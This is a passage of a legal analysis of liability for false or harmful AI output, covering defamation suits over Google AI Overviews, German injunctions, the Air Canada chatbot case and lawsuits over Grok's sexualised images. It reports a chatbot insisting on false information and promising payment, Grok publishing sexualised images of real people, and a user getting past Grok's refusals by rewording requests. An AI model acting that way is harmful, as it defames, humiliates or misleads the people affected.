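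Google's main argument, made in a reply brief of 12 January 2026 according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), was that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because they carry disclaimers. The disclaimer it cited warns that Overviews "may include mistakes". Durkin did not decide whether such a warning works. The complaint did not mention one, and Keene maintained that none appeared in his lawyer's test searches. The extracts in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) show that Durkin left the factual dispute over whether a disclaimer was present for later and analysed the Overviews as if there were none.

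Durkin did reject two other arguments. Google argued that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia page, but Durkin replied that many ordinary users would not, because they had no reason to question the Overview, and that a citation makes a statement look more reliable. Google also cited *Walters*. Durkin found that case "wholly distinct" because asking a chatbot to produce a piece of work, and then receiving repeated signs that it was false, is different from a basic search. He quoted Google's own description of search as meant to connect users to "relevant and reliable information". A company that advertises its results this way will have trouble arguing that users don't trust them.

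The distinction between a chatbot and a search engine may not last, however. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not open links, but many chatbots now search the web and cite sources in their answers, much like AI Overviews. If citations make an Overview more believable, they should do the same for a chatbot's answer, which would put the developer in a position closer to Google's in *Keene* than to OpenAI's in *Walters*.

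The remaining question is what effect a displayed disclaimer would have. Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, defends the outcome in *Walters* because it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. A rule that gave them no credit for warnings would discourage warnings, and some users do read them and check. In reply, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who prefaces each story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", as Law360 reported in *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He argued that libel law would look very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough. Goldman is much less sympathetic to Walters but makes the same point on his blog, writing that "this litigation genre is moot" if the disclaimers are sufficient.

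A general disclaimer is weak because it accompanies true and false answers alike. Suppose a reader reads in a search summary that Keene is in prison for life, and such summaries are right 95% of the time. Even if she takes the disclaimer seriously, she should still think the claim is probably true, and she would be sensible not to hire him. ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, by contrast, gave Riehl a reason to distrust that particular answer. Courts would do well to distinguish between these warnings and to give a general disclaimer some weight, but rarely enough to end a case.

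None of the courts in the rulings described here has had to choose. Cason had specific warnings to consider as well as general ones, and Durkin left the disclaimer out of his analysis. The complaint before Judge Adams, who refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* in Delaware in July 2026, did not discuss the disclaimer either.

### Does notice turn an innocent error into a knowing one?

Probably no one at Google knew that an AI Overview had wrongly stated that Keene was sentenced to life in prison before someone complained, but someone there knew afterwards. When Google learned of the error could decide the case, because Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

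Google's software can generate a false claim again after the company has heard that it is false, whereas a newspaper that learns of a mistake after printing it did not know about the mistake when it published. Keene says he complained on 27 May 2025, on 31 May and after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised each time and attributed the statements to an error by its AI.

On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint with newer examples. Google had not responded to it when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing the next day. Everything in the table is his allegation.

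| Date of the Overview | What it allegedly stated about Keene | Complaints Google had already received |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Serving life without parole, in one version for three murders | None at first, then one |
| 27 June 2025 | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Two |
| 15 June 2026 | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Three, and the lawsuit |
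| 8 July 2026 | A "successful drug/gun dealer" | Three, and the lawsuit |
| 27 September 2026 | A "former drug-dealing kingpin" | Three, and the lawsuit |
| 28 September 2026 | Sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | Three, and the lawsuit |

The Overview of 15 June 2026 is his best evidence. If it appeared as he says, Google published a claim about a year after he had told the company it was false and had already sued over it.

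The later statements help him less. Keene says that he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge, but none of the 2025 Overviews at issue mentioned guns, so his complaints about them gave Google no particular reason to know this. He did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy and receive ten years, so part of the September statement is true, and a jury might take "kingpin" as an exaggeration. Models rarely repeat themselves word for word, so courts will have to decide how closely a new falsehood must match the one in the complaint. Requiring identical wording would make notice almost useless, but treating any complaint as notice of every future error about the same person would come close to the strict liability that Cason rejected.

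Volokh's comment on another suit, *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (Reason, 2025), considers the company's knowledge rather than the AI's. On that approach, a claimant who has notified the company doesn't need to prove what the model represented as true, which avoids most of the difficult evidence about internal states. The claimant may still have to show that the right people at the company knew, because in the 1964 case that created the actual malice standard, the Supreme Court looked at the knowledge of those responsible for the publication. Google could argue that the employees who answered Keene's complaints played no part in generating Overviews, and that nobody decided to publish the one in June 2026. Keene could answer that Google chose how to divide the work, and that its complaints staff exist to pass on this kind of information. His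 argument seems stronger, especially if Google did apologise, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its engineers ignorant.

Even so, Google could know that an old statement was false without knowing that the software would repeat it. Keene alleges that Google "failed to take reasonable steps to correct misinformation" over seventeen months and offers this as proof of actual malice, but such a failure is ordinarily only negligence. If Google's engineers tried to fix the problem and failed, that suggests carelessness at most. If they did nothing for a year while the apologies went out, a jury could more easily find that the company recklessly disregarded the truth. Google's internal records from after 27 May 2025 may therefore matter more than expert testimony about the model.

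The alleged apology could help either side. Google would find it hard to defend a statement as true after apologising for it. But an apology for "an unknown error" by an AI platform supports Google's likely account that the software malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm.

Google can also cite *Walters*, where Cason relied on OpenAI's general efforts against hallucination when she found no actual malice. According to Goldman's blog, the order implies that such efforts rule out actual malice altogether. That goes too far for a case like Keene's, because Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction and Cason therefore had no ignored complaint to consider. Heavy spending on accuracy in general does not explain why a company left one known falsehood in place.

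Notice would help a private person like Doe even more, because she needs to prove only negligence. Without notice, she would have to show how a careful developer trains a model, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked. If the operator ignored her letter, the jury could consider a much simpler question: what a careful company does with such a letter. The company could, for instance, stop showing generated answers to searches for her name, an approach related to Volokh's proposal for notice and blocking. But notice helps only with later outputs. If Doe first learns of the error when she loses a job over it, her complaint comes too late to show that the company knew about the error beforehand.

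### Lost contracts and the question of damages

A Minnesota solar contractor has alleged the kind of loss Walters lacked. In *LTL LED v. Google*, the company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, sued over AI Overviews that said the state attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that no government had sued the firm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and according to the complaint, former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that Wolf River had settled such a suit.

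Four of the firm's officers are also suing because some Overviews named them. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, they claim that Google cited numerous sources for the accusation, none of which supported it. Keene makes a similar allegation about Wikipedia.

If the customers testify as the complaint suggests, their evidence would prove publication as well as bear on the size of the loss, because they are identifiable readers who saw the statement. Google could still argue that a reasonable reader would have been more sceptical, but these were ordinary customers with money at stake who apparently believed an Overview enough to cancel a contract.

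A letter that Google received with the complaint on 14 March 2025 put the damage at $24.7 million for 2024 alone. The reasons some customers gave for cancelling don't prove that the Overviews caused a loss of that size, since people cancel solar contracts for many reasons. Wolf River would have to show how many of the customers who cancelled had seen the claim and would otherwise have gone ahead.

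So far the rulings have mostly concerned which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the company had filed for the move too late and sent the case back to Minnesota state court. He did not decide whether the Overviews were defamatory. The change of court may still matter. Large companies tend to prefer federal courts, according to Reason (2026), partly because they fear local bias and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

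Keene's losses are harder to measure. He alleges that family, friends and acquaintances saw two of the 2025 Overviews, and his amended complaint names people who saw the same or similar results. It also describes the statements as "accessible to tens of millions of users daily", but far fewer people will have searched for his net worth. The amended complaint gives two figures, one of at least $2.5 million and another that appears to mean $250 million but has full stops in place of commas. Bot Mutiny found no explanation for the difference.

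No American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot when Feiner wrote *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* in about November 2025. The 2026 rulings in *Keene* and *LTL LED* awarded none either, because both dealt with preliminary questions. A developer that fears losing can also settle, as Meta did in an earlier suit by Starbuck, leaving the questions about disclaimers and notice undecided.

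## How do courts elsewhere treat a model's mistakes?

The leading German cases over false AI output concern injunctions, not the damages that Mark Walters and James Keene sought. A German court can order a company to stop publishing a falsehood without finding that anyone was careless. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued such an order against Google, whose AI Overviews had accused two publishers of running a scam. Although headed "Final Judgment", the decision ended only a fast-track proceeding for a preliminary injunction, and Google can appeal.

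### The Munich ruling against Google

One claimant is a Munich publishing house that sells the books and magazines of twelve imprints through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes mainly on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the text, customers took out paid subscriptions by accident, received demands for money they had already paid and could not open digital content they had bought, and the firm kept changing its name to avoid identification. The Overview also included advice not to pay unjustified bills. An Overview on 26 January added that customers were charged for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone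 calls that many of them could not remember.

Both Overviews connected the publishers with other firms. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers. The German publishers' and booksellers' association denied any connection in an affidavit, as PPC Land reports, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. This looks like a model error, perhaps caused by confusing businesses with similar names, but the court did not investigate how it arose.

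Google argued that it had only run a search engine. German law distinguishes a *direct interferer*, who causes an infringement, from an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classed search engines as indirect interferers. They need to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot vet every third-party website.

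The Munich court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, which made Google a direct interferer. Part of its reasoning was that the Overviews had a structure that none of the linked pages had. They answered the query with a "Yes", sorted the material under headings such as "Typical scams" and, in the January 20 text, ended with advice. The court also reasoned that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

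The court gave more weight to content. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequent name changes, so those claims originated in the Overviews. The court also worried about a gap in legal protection. The owners of the linked pages had not made the false statements, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some investigation to disprove.

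Some of these reasons apply to more cases than others. If an Overview accurately summarised a defamatory newspaper article, the argument from form would still make Google a direct interferer, because the summary would be in Google's own words. The other two arguments would not, because the claim would have a source and the person defamed could sue the newspaper. The Munich court did not have to choose between the broader and narrower reasoning. A higher court that wanted to protect ordinary summaries could adopt only the narrower reasoning.

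The court also explained why the 2018 reasoning did not fit. People can find their way around the internet with links alone, so an Overview is a convenience. Google can also check an Overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. At the hearing, Google claimed that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained. They sent a letter and an email on 2 February 2026, and when Google replied that it could not process the email, they used its online form. They say that a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the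 Overview was. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, so a company that receives a complaint may have to compare the Overview with its sources.

### "Users know to check"

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected the defence. LG München I (2026), the official German text, states that speakers are not ordinarily released from liability for a statement just because further research could disprove it. German press law already applies this principle to newspapers, because many people read a front-page headline without opening the paper. The court added that the Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

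Judge Durkin reached a similar conclusion about links in *Keene* four months later. Neither ruling settles the effect of a prominent warning. The Munich court found that the Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. A menu beside each one opened a box of further explanations, but the court did not discuss that box when it rejected the defence. The court's principle about further research would still make it hard for Google to win with a general disclaimer, which is mostly advice to do further research.

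### Where the publishers lost

The publishers failed on two of the claims they wanted banned. The January 20 Overview had named a debt-collection agency, and the publishers wanted to stop Google from claiming that they worked with it. German law makes the speaker prove seriously damaging factual claims, and the unhappy customer reviews Google cited did not prove most of those on the list. But the court did not consider using a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their affidavit did not mention it.

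The publishers' other failed claim concerned the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that this statement appeared in neither Overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. That seems mistaken, because the January 20 Overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning that Verlagshaus24 involves a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. One could argue that the sentence describes the scheme and not the publishers, but the court did not make that argument. Because these two claims failed, the publishers together had to pay a fifth of the court fees, and Google had to pay the rest.

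The Munich court treated the sentence about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German constitutional law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. Google still lost on this sentence because the opinion rested mainly on the invented connection with the other firms. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. In American cases, by contrast, the lack of a human author helps companies on the question of fault.

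Google told reporters that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No decision on an appeal has been reported since.

### Why an injunction does not need fault

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which courts apply to reputation as well as property, lets a claimant demand that whoever caused an unlawful interference end it. The Munich court stated expressly that fault is irrelevant. The claimant needs an unlawful statement, a defendant to whom the law attributes it, and a risk that it will happen again. The order governs future conduct, so the court need not decide whether anyone deserves blame for the past.

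Google argued that there was no risk of the claims reappearing, because its system had stopped displaying the texts after a revision by machine learning. The court replied that Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, which is the usual way to remove this risk in Germany. Google also could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again, the court said, so the model's unpredictability counted against the company.

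This is why the cause of the error mattered so little in Munich. The publishers did not need an expert on hallucination or access to Google's logs. If the model had linked the unconnected firms through strategic deception rather than by mistake, the publishers would have needed the same order and the same evidence.

Damages, by contrast, require intent or negligence under Section 823 of the Civil Code. If the publishers sued over lost sales, the court would have to ask what a careful company would have done, the issue on which Walters lost. Google's slow response to their complaints would probably help their case more than any theory about its model.

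Fault also becomes relevant again if Google breaks the order, because German courts penalize only culpable breaches. The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of Google's managers. Google could then argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution and that the model produced the sentence anyway. As with Keene's complaints, the parties might also dispute whether the order covers a reworded accusation.

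An injunction of this kind would give Jane Doe a fairly simple way to stop a chatbot from calling her an embezzler. She would have to show that the company's system had produced the statement and might do so again. But the order would not compensate her for a job she had already lost.

### Do other German courts agree?

Hamburg's regional court had reached a similar result on 23 September 2025, in an interim order against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok had publicly given a user of the social network X a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

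LG Hamburg (2025) gives less than a page of reasoning. xAI had to prove the statement was true but made no submission on this, so the court treated it as false. AI authorship made no difference. Grok advertised its statements as based on facts, and the court thought this would lead users to give them particular weight. xAI had at least adopted the post as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The order shows how easily a claimant can win when the company does not defend the statement, but the lack of a defence also makes it weak evidence of how a contested case would go. xAI could still challenge the order.

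On 10 September 2025, thirteen days before the Hamburg order, a Frankfurt court refused an injunction against Google. A group of plastic surgeons had complained about an AI Overview on penis enlargement. It stated that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outside the body, when in fact they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The group argued under competition law that Google was abusing its dominant position and driving patients away.

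The Frankfurt judges thought that a false Overview could in principle be an unlawful obstruction of business, especially on a medical subject. But they found this text "ultimately not false" because later bullet points explained the operation correctly, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. They also doubted Google's argument that it had no influence over what the system wrote but, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, left open whether the text was Google's own statement. The ruling supports reading an Overview as a whole. That approach would not have saved Google in Munich, because the rest of the text there repeated the accusation in more detail.

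The German rulings have converged less than Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* suggests. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It held that users understand such summaries as coming from other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach because treating every answer as the company's own could push companies to suppress too much.

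The Berlin court was deciding whether a summary was the company's own commercial communication, so its ruling doesn't directly contradict Munich's. But the two courts disagree about what users think they are reading. The Berlin view would have a strange result in the Munich case, where readers may well have believed that the accusations came from other websites. They would have been wrong, and that mistaken belief made the accusations more convincing.

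### When a chatbot misinforms its own user

The publishers and Campact had no dealings with the chatbot that harmed them. A user who relies on a false answer has dealt with the chatbot directly, and the outcome may depend on whether it gave that answer on behalf of the company that offered it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

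The tribunal ruled for Moffatt on the merits on 14 February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just another part of the website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct page, but the tribunal found that he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

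Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault, unlike the Munich injunction. The tribunal found fault because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to know why the answer was wrong. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and since it dated from 2022, it may have followed a script instead of using a language model. The decision does not bind other courts.

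A German appeal court in Hamm took a similar approach on 12 May 2026, in a case against a cosmetic surgery clinic. The chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court ordered the clinic to stop and, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed a further appeal, so the ruling was not yet final (judgment text published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association).

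In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim for 9,999 yuan against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, in a judgment that Chinese media reported in January 2026. The user, a man surnamed Liang, had asked the chatbot about a university in 2025 and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies that defended the information, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

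The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the developer. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and the developer had neither used the chatbot to express its intentions nor agreed to be bound by its output. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of money. Because the court treated the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, Liang had to prove fault. He could not do so because the developer had warned users about errors and taken recognised steps to improve accuracy. He also did not prove any actual loss.

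The facts help explain why Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer while the Chinese developer did not have to honour its model's offer of compensation. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its own fares, it knew the correct answer, and a customer would naturally take the chatbot's reply as the airline's. The Chinese developer had no special knowledge of the university and had never authorised anything like the offer.

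What the chatbot said matters more than the country where the case was heard. If Air Canada's chatbot had promised Moffatt 100,000 dollars for any mistake, he would have had a much weaker claim to the money. If the Chinese chatbot had misstated the price of its developer's own subscription, the court's reasoning about random promises would not have applied well.

Neither case offers much guidance on Doe's situation, because Doe, unlike Liang, saw no warning and had no chance to check the answer before someone else acted on it.

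### The data-protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects only natural persons, so someone like Doe could use it but the Munich publishers could not. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction from the company and complain to a regulator if it refuses.

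The privacy group noyb used this route for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. Filing the complaint does not establish that its allegations are true.

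The accuracy principle does not require publication, so Holmen could complain even if only he had seen the accusation. The statement does not have to be damaging either. In April 2024 noyb had filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

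That reply shows where the accuracy principle is hard to apply. A newspaper can correct a birthday in its archive, but a language model may contain no stored entry to correct, only a tendency to generate plausible dates. A developer could argue that it has taken every reasonable step by adding a search function and a filter. noyb argues that a small disclaimer does not permit a company to spread false information, and that a company should not use a model to produce data about people if it cannot do so accurately.

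The GDPR also allows people to claim compensation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a company is liable only if it was at fault, but that the law presumes fault unless the company disproves it. In a claim like Holmen's, OpenAI would therefore have to show that it had been careful. In Georgia, the burden of proving fault was on Walters.

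## Who is liable when a user orders the fabrication?

The former colleague who orders a fake news report of Jane Doe's conviction and posts it is liable as its author. He chose the claim and published it knowing it was false, so Doe can prove fault without any evidence about how the model works. Even if a court treated her as a public figure, she could prove actual malice from the chat log. He can't avoid liability because the chatbot wrote the sentences, just as he couldn't if a ghostwriter had written them.

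A person can also be liable for spreading a fabrication that someone else made. On 1 December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the blogger Milagro Cooper, known as Milagro Gramz, liable for defaming the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, intentionally causing her emotional distress and promoting an altered sexual depiction of her in violation of a Florida statute. Cooper had not made the depiction, an AI-generated video, but she had "liked" it on X and told her followers to look at her likes. The defamation finding mainly concerned other things she had said about the rapper. The jury awarded $75,000, but the judge removed the defamation award, leaving $59,000, because the rapper had not given the notice that Florida law requires before a libel suit against the media.

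No AI company was a defendant in that case. Doe might want to sue one because her former colleague may be anonymous or have no money. A ghostwriter who knew the story was false could be liable alongside the person who hired him, but a chatbot company will usually know nothing about it.

### The lawsuits over Grok

The main test of developers' liability is the litigation over sexualised images of real people that users ordered from Grok. Its developer, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users of X, which belongs to the same group, could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit someone's photograph, and Grok would publicly reply with the result. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, image generation opened to all X users in December 2025, and xAI restricted it again on 8 January. One complaint, summarised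 in ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*, alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that 41% to 65% of them (roughly 1.8 to 2.9 million) contained sexualised content.

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, she argues that Grok has a design defect and that xAI is therefore strictly liable. She also alleges that when she objected, Grok promised to stop, but the defendants then cut off her income from X and generated many more images of her.

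xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The rulings so far are interim and mostly concern where the dispute belongs. In January a federal judge denied her request for emergency relief but ordered xAI to explain why she should not get an injunction (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). The latest, which Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported on 8 July, refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

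Two groups of plaintiffs have filed proposed class actions in California. The complaint of 23 January 2026 alleges design and manufacturing defects, and negligence in failing to use standard safety measures. It also alleges that xAI knew about the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

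xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move that case to Texas or pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted X's terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. Pitts refused both requests in late September 2026, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. He has not decided whether xAI is liable.

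Three plaintiffs from Tennessee filed the other class action on 16 March 2026. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, have since added Stability AI as a defendant. They allege that it released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built "nudify" apps on them. A developer in that position can't suspend a user who runs the model on his own computer. It may also never see a prompt, so the plaintiffs have to rely on what it did before release.

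xAI's answer to the accusations is that users, and not the company, generated the images, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*. That is true in the sense that users gave the orders. Whether it is a defence depends partly on an American statute from 1996.

### Does Section 230 protect the developer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. If a user writes a libel and posts it on X, the victim can sue the user but not X. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of the information. A user and a company can therefore both be content providers for the same image, and Section 230 does not protect the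 company from liability for content it helped develop.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court contrasted this with providing "neutral tools" that users may turn to unlawful ends. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It lost its protection for that questionnaire but kept it for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

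A model that copies the user's words resembles the blank box. If Doe's colleague types "Jane Doe was convicted of embezzlement" and asks the chatbot to correct his spelling, the accusation comes entirely from him, and the company should keep its protection.

If he asks for a news report of her conviction, the model has to invent details he didn't supply, such as a judge, a sum of money and perhaps a remark from a disappointed employer, and these make the story more believable. The company could reply that the bare accusation is already defamatory and that the details only carry out his order. This argument is reasonable for text but weaker for images. Someone who asks for a sexualised image of a real person supplies a request and perhaps an ordinary photograph, both lawful to show, and the model creates the unlawful part. St. Clair makes a similar argument in her complaint, quoted in The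 Verge Today's *Ashley st clair elon musk grok undressing lawsuit* (2026): "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

If the maker advertised the unlawful use, the result may depend on the court. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a service is responsible for content if it specifically encourages what is offensive about it. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a different appeals court rejected encouragement as a test and protected a gossip site that selected users' defamatory posts and added its own comments. A company that sold its chatbot for making fake news reports about one's enemies would probably lose its protection under *Accusearch*. *Dirty World* would help it more, but the users of that site had written the defamatory posts themselves.

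Plaintiffs can't always avoid Section 230 by suing over the advertising alone. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 barred a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried scam apps. The judge dismissed the claim, but Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs may file an amended version. xAI could cite the ruling, but its own model made the images, while other companies made the apps in Google's store.

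None of the Grok rulings described here decides whether Section 230 applies. St. Clair's position seems stronger for images, mainly because of the words "in part". Even if she is right and Section 230 does not apply, she would still have to prove that Grok was defective.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Section 230 does not apply in England, where the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court on 3 June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She wants damages, a formal acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order that xAI comply with British law (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

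The company's written defence is dated 29 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI removed the images that broke its terms. The company argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the others as artificial and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

English judges consider that expectation first in a privacy claim. The Court of Appeal accepted in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private even if it is false, so xAI cannot rely only on the images being fake. It has to argue that a viewer who knows an image is invented learns nothing about the person in it. That would be a good answer to a defamation claim, much as Riehl's disbelief helped OpenAI in *Walters*. It is less convincing here, because a sexualised image can humiliate someone even if every viewer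 knows it is fake.

On data protection, xAI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". The law places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides the purposes and means of processing personal data. A company can decide both without writing each request. The EU's highest court held in 2014 that Google was a controller of the personal data in its search results, even though users type the searches.

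Asato also disputes how passive xAI was. She says it admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the evidence supports her, xAI wrote part of the instructions that reached the model. Asato now also wants a court order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, and xAI denies that she is entitled to one. The case was still at the written-argument stage in November 2026, and the court had not ruled on liability.

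### What the companies told consumers

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, X Corp. and two xAI companies on 23 November 2026. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states mainly allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which is closer to St. Clair's theory. The City of Baltimore (2026) had brought a consumer protection suit in March.

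Virginia's statute allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's allows up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation. Both states also want injunctions, which could affect the companies more than the penalties if a judge orders specific changes to Grok.

The states' allegation that the companies presented Grok as safe is in tension with Virginia's further allegation that they removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Someone who chose Grok because it was permissive would have little basis for complaining about that. The two allegations are compatible if "spicy" meant only some kinds of nudity. Musk wrote on X on 14 January 2026 that Grok was supposed to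 allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A person who posted a photograph in reliance on that kind of limit could have been misled, even though the companies openly advertised adult content.

On the day the suits were filed, X's safety team said that X and Grok prohibit such images and that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards. This defence is stronger against the charge that xAI made the images than against the charge that it misdescribed its safeguards, because if users could bypass them easily, the companies may have promised more protection than they provided. On 2 December 2026, Popular AI described the allegations as unresolved.

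### When the developer sues the user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood of South Carolina in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material (*xAI v. Harwood*). According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI says he opened accounts under false identities and kept altering his requests after Grok refused them. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of the platform. Harwood also faces criminal charges, and he had not publicly responded to the civil suit when The Next Web reported on it.

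If xAI proves its account, Harwood is clearly responsible for what he made, but that doesn't clear xAI. On its own account, Grok recognised the requests as forbidden, and he then got past the safeguards by rewording them. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with this probability:

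1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

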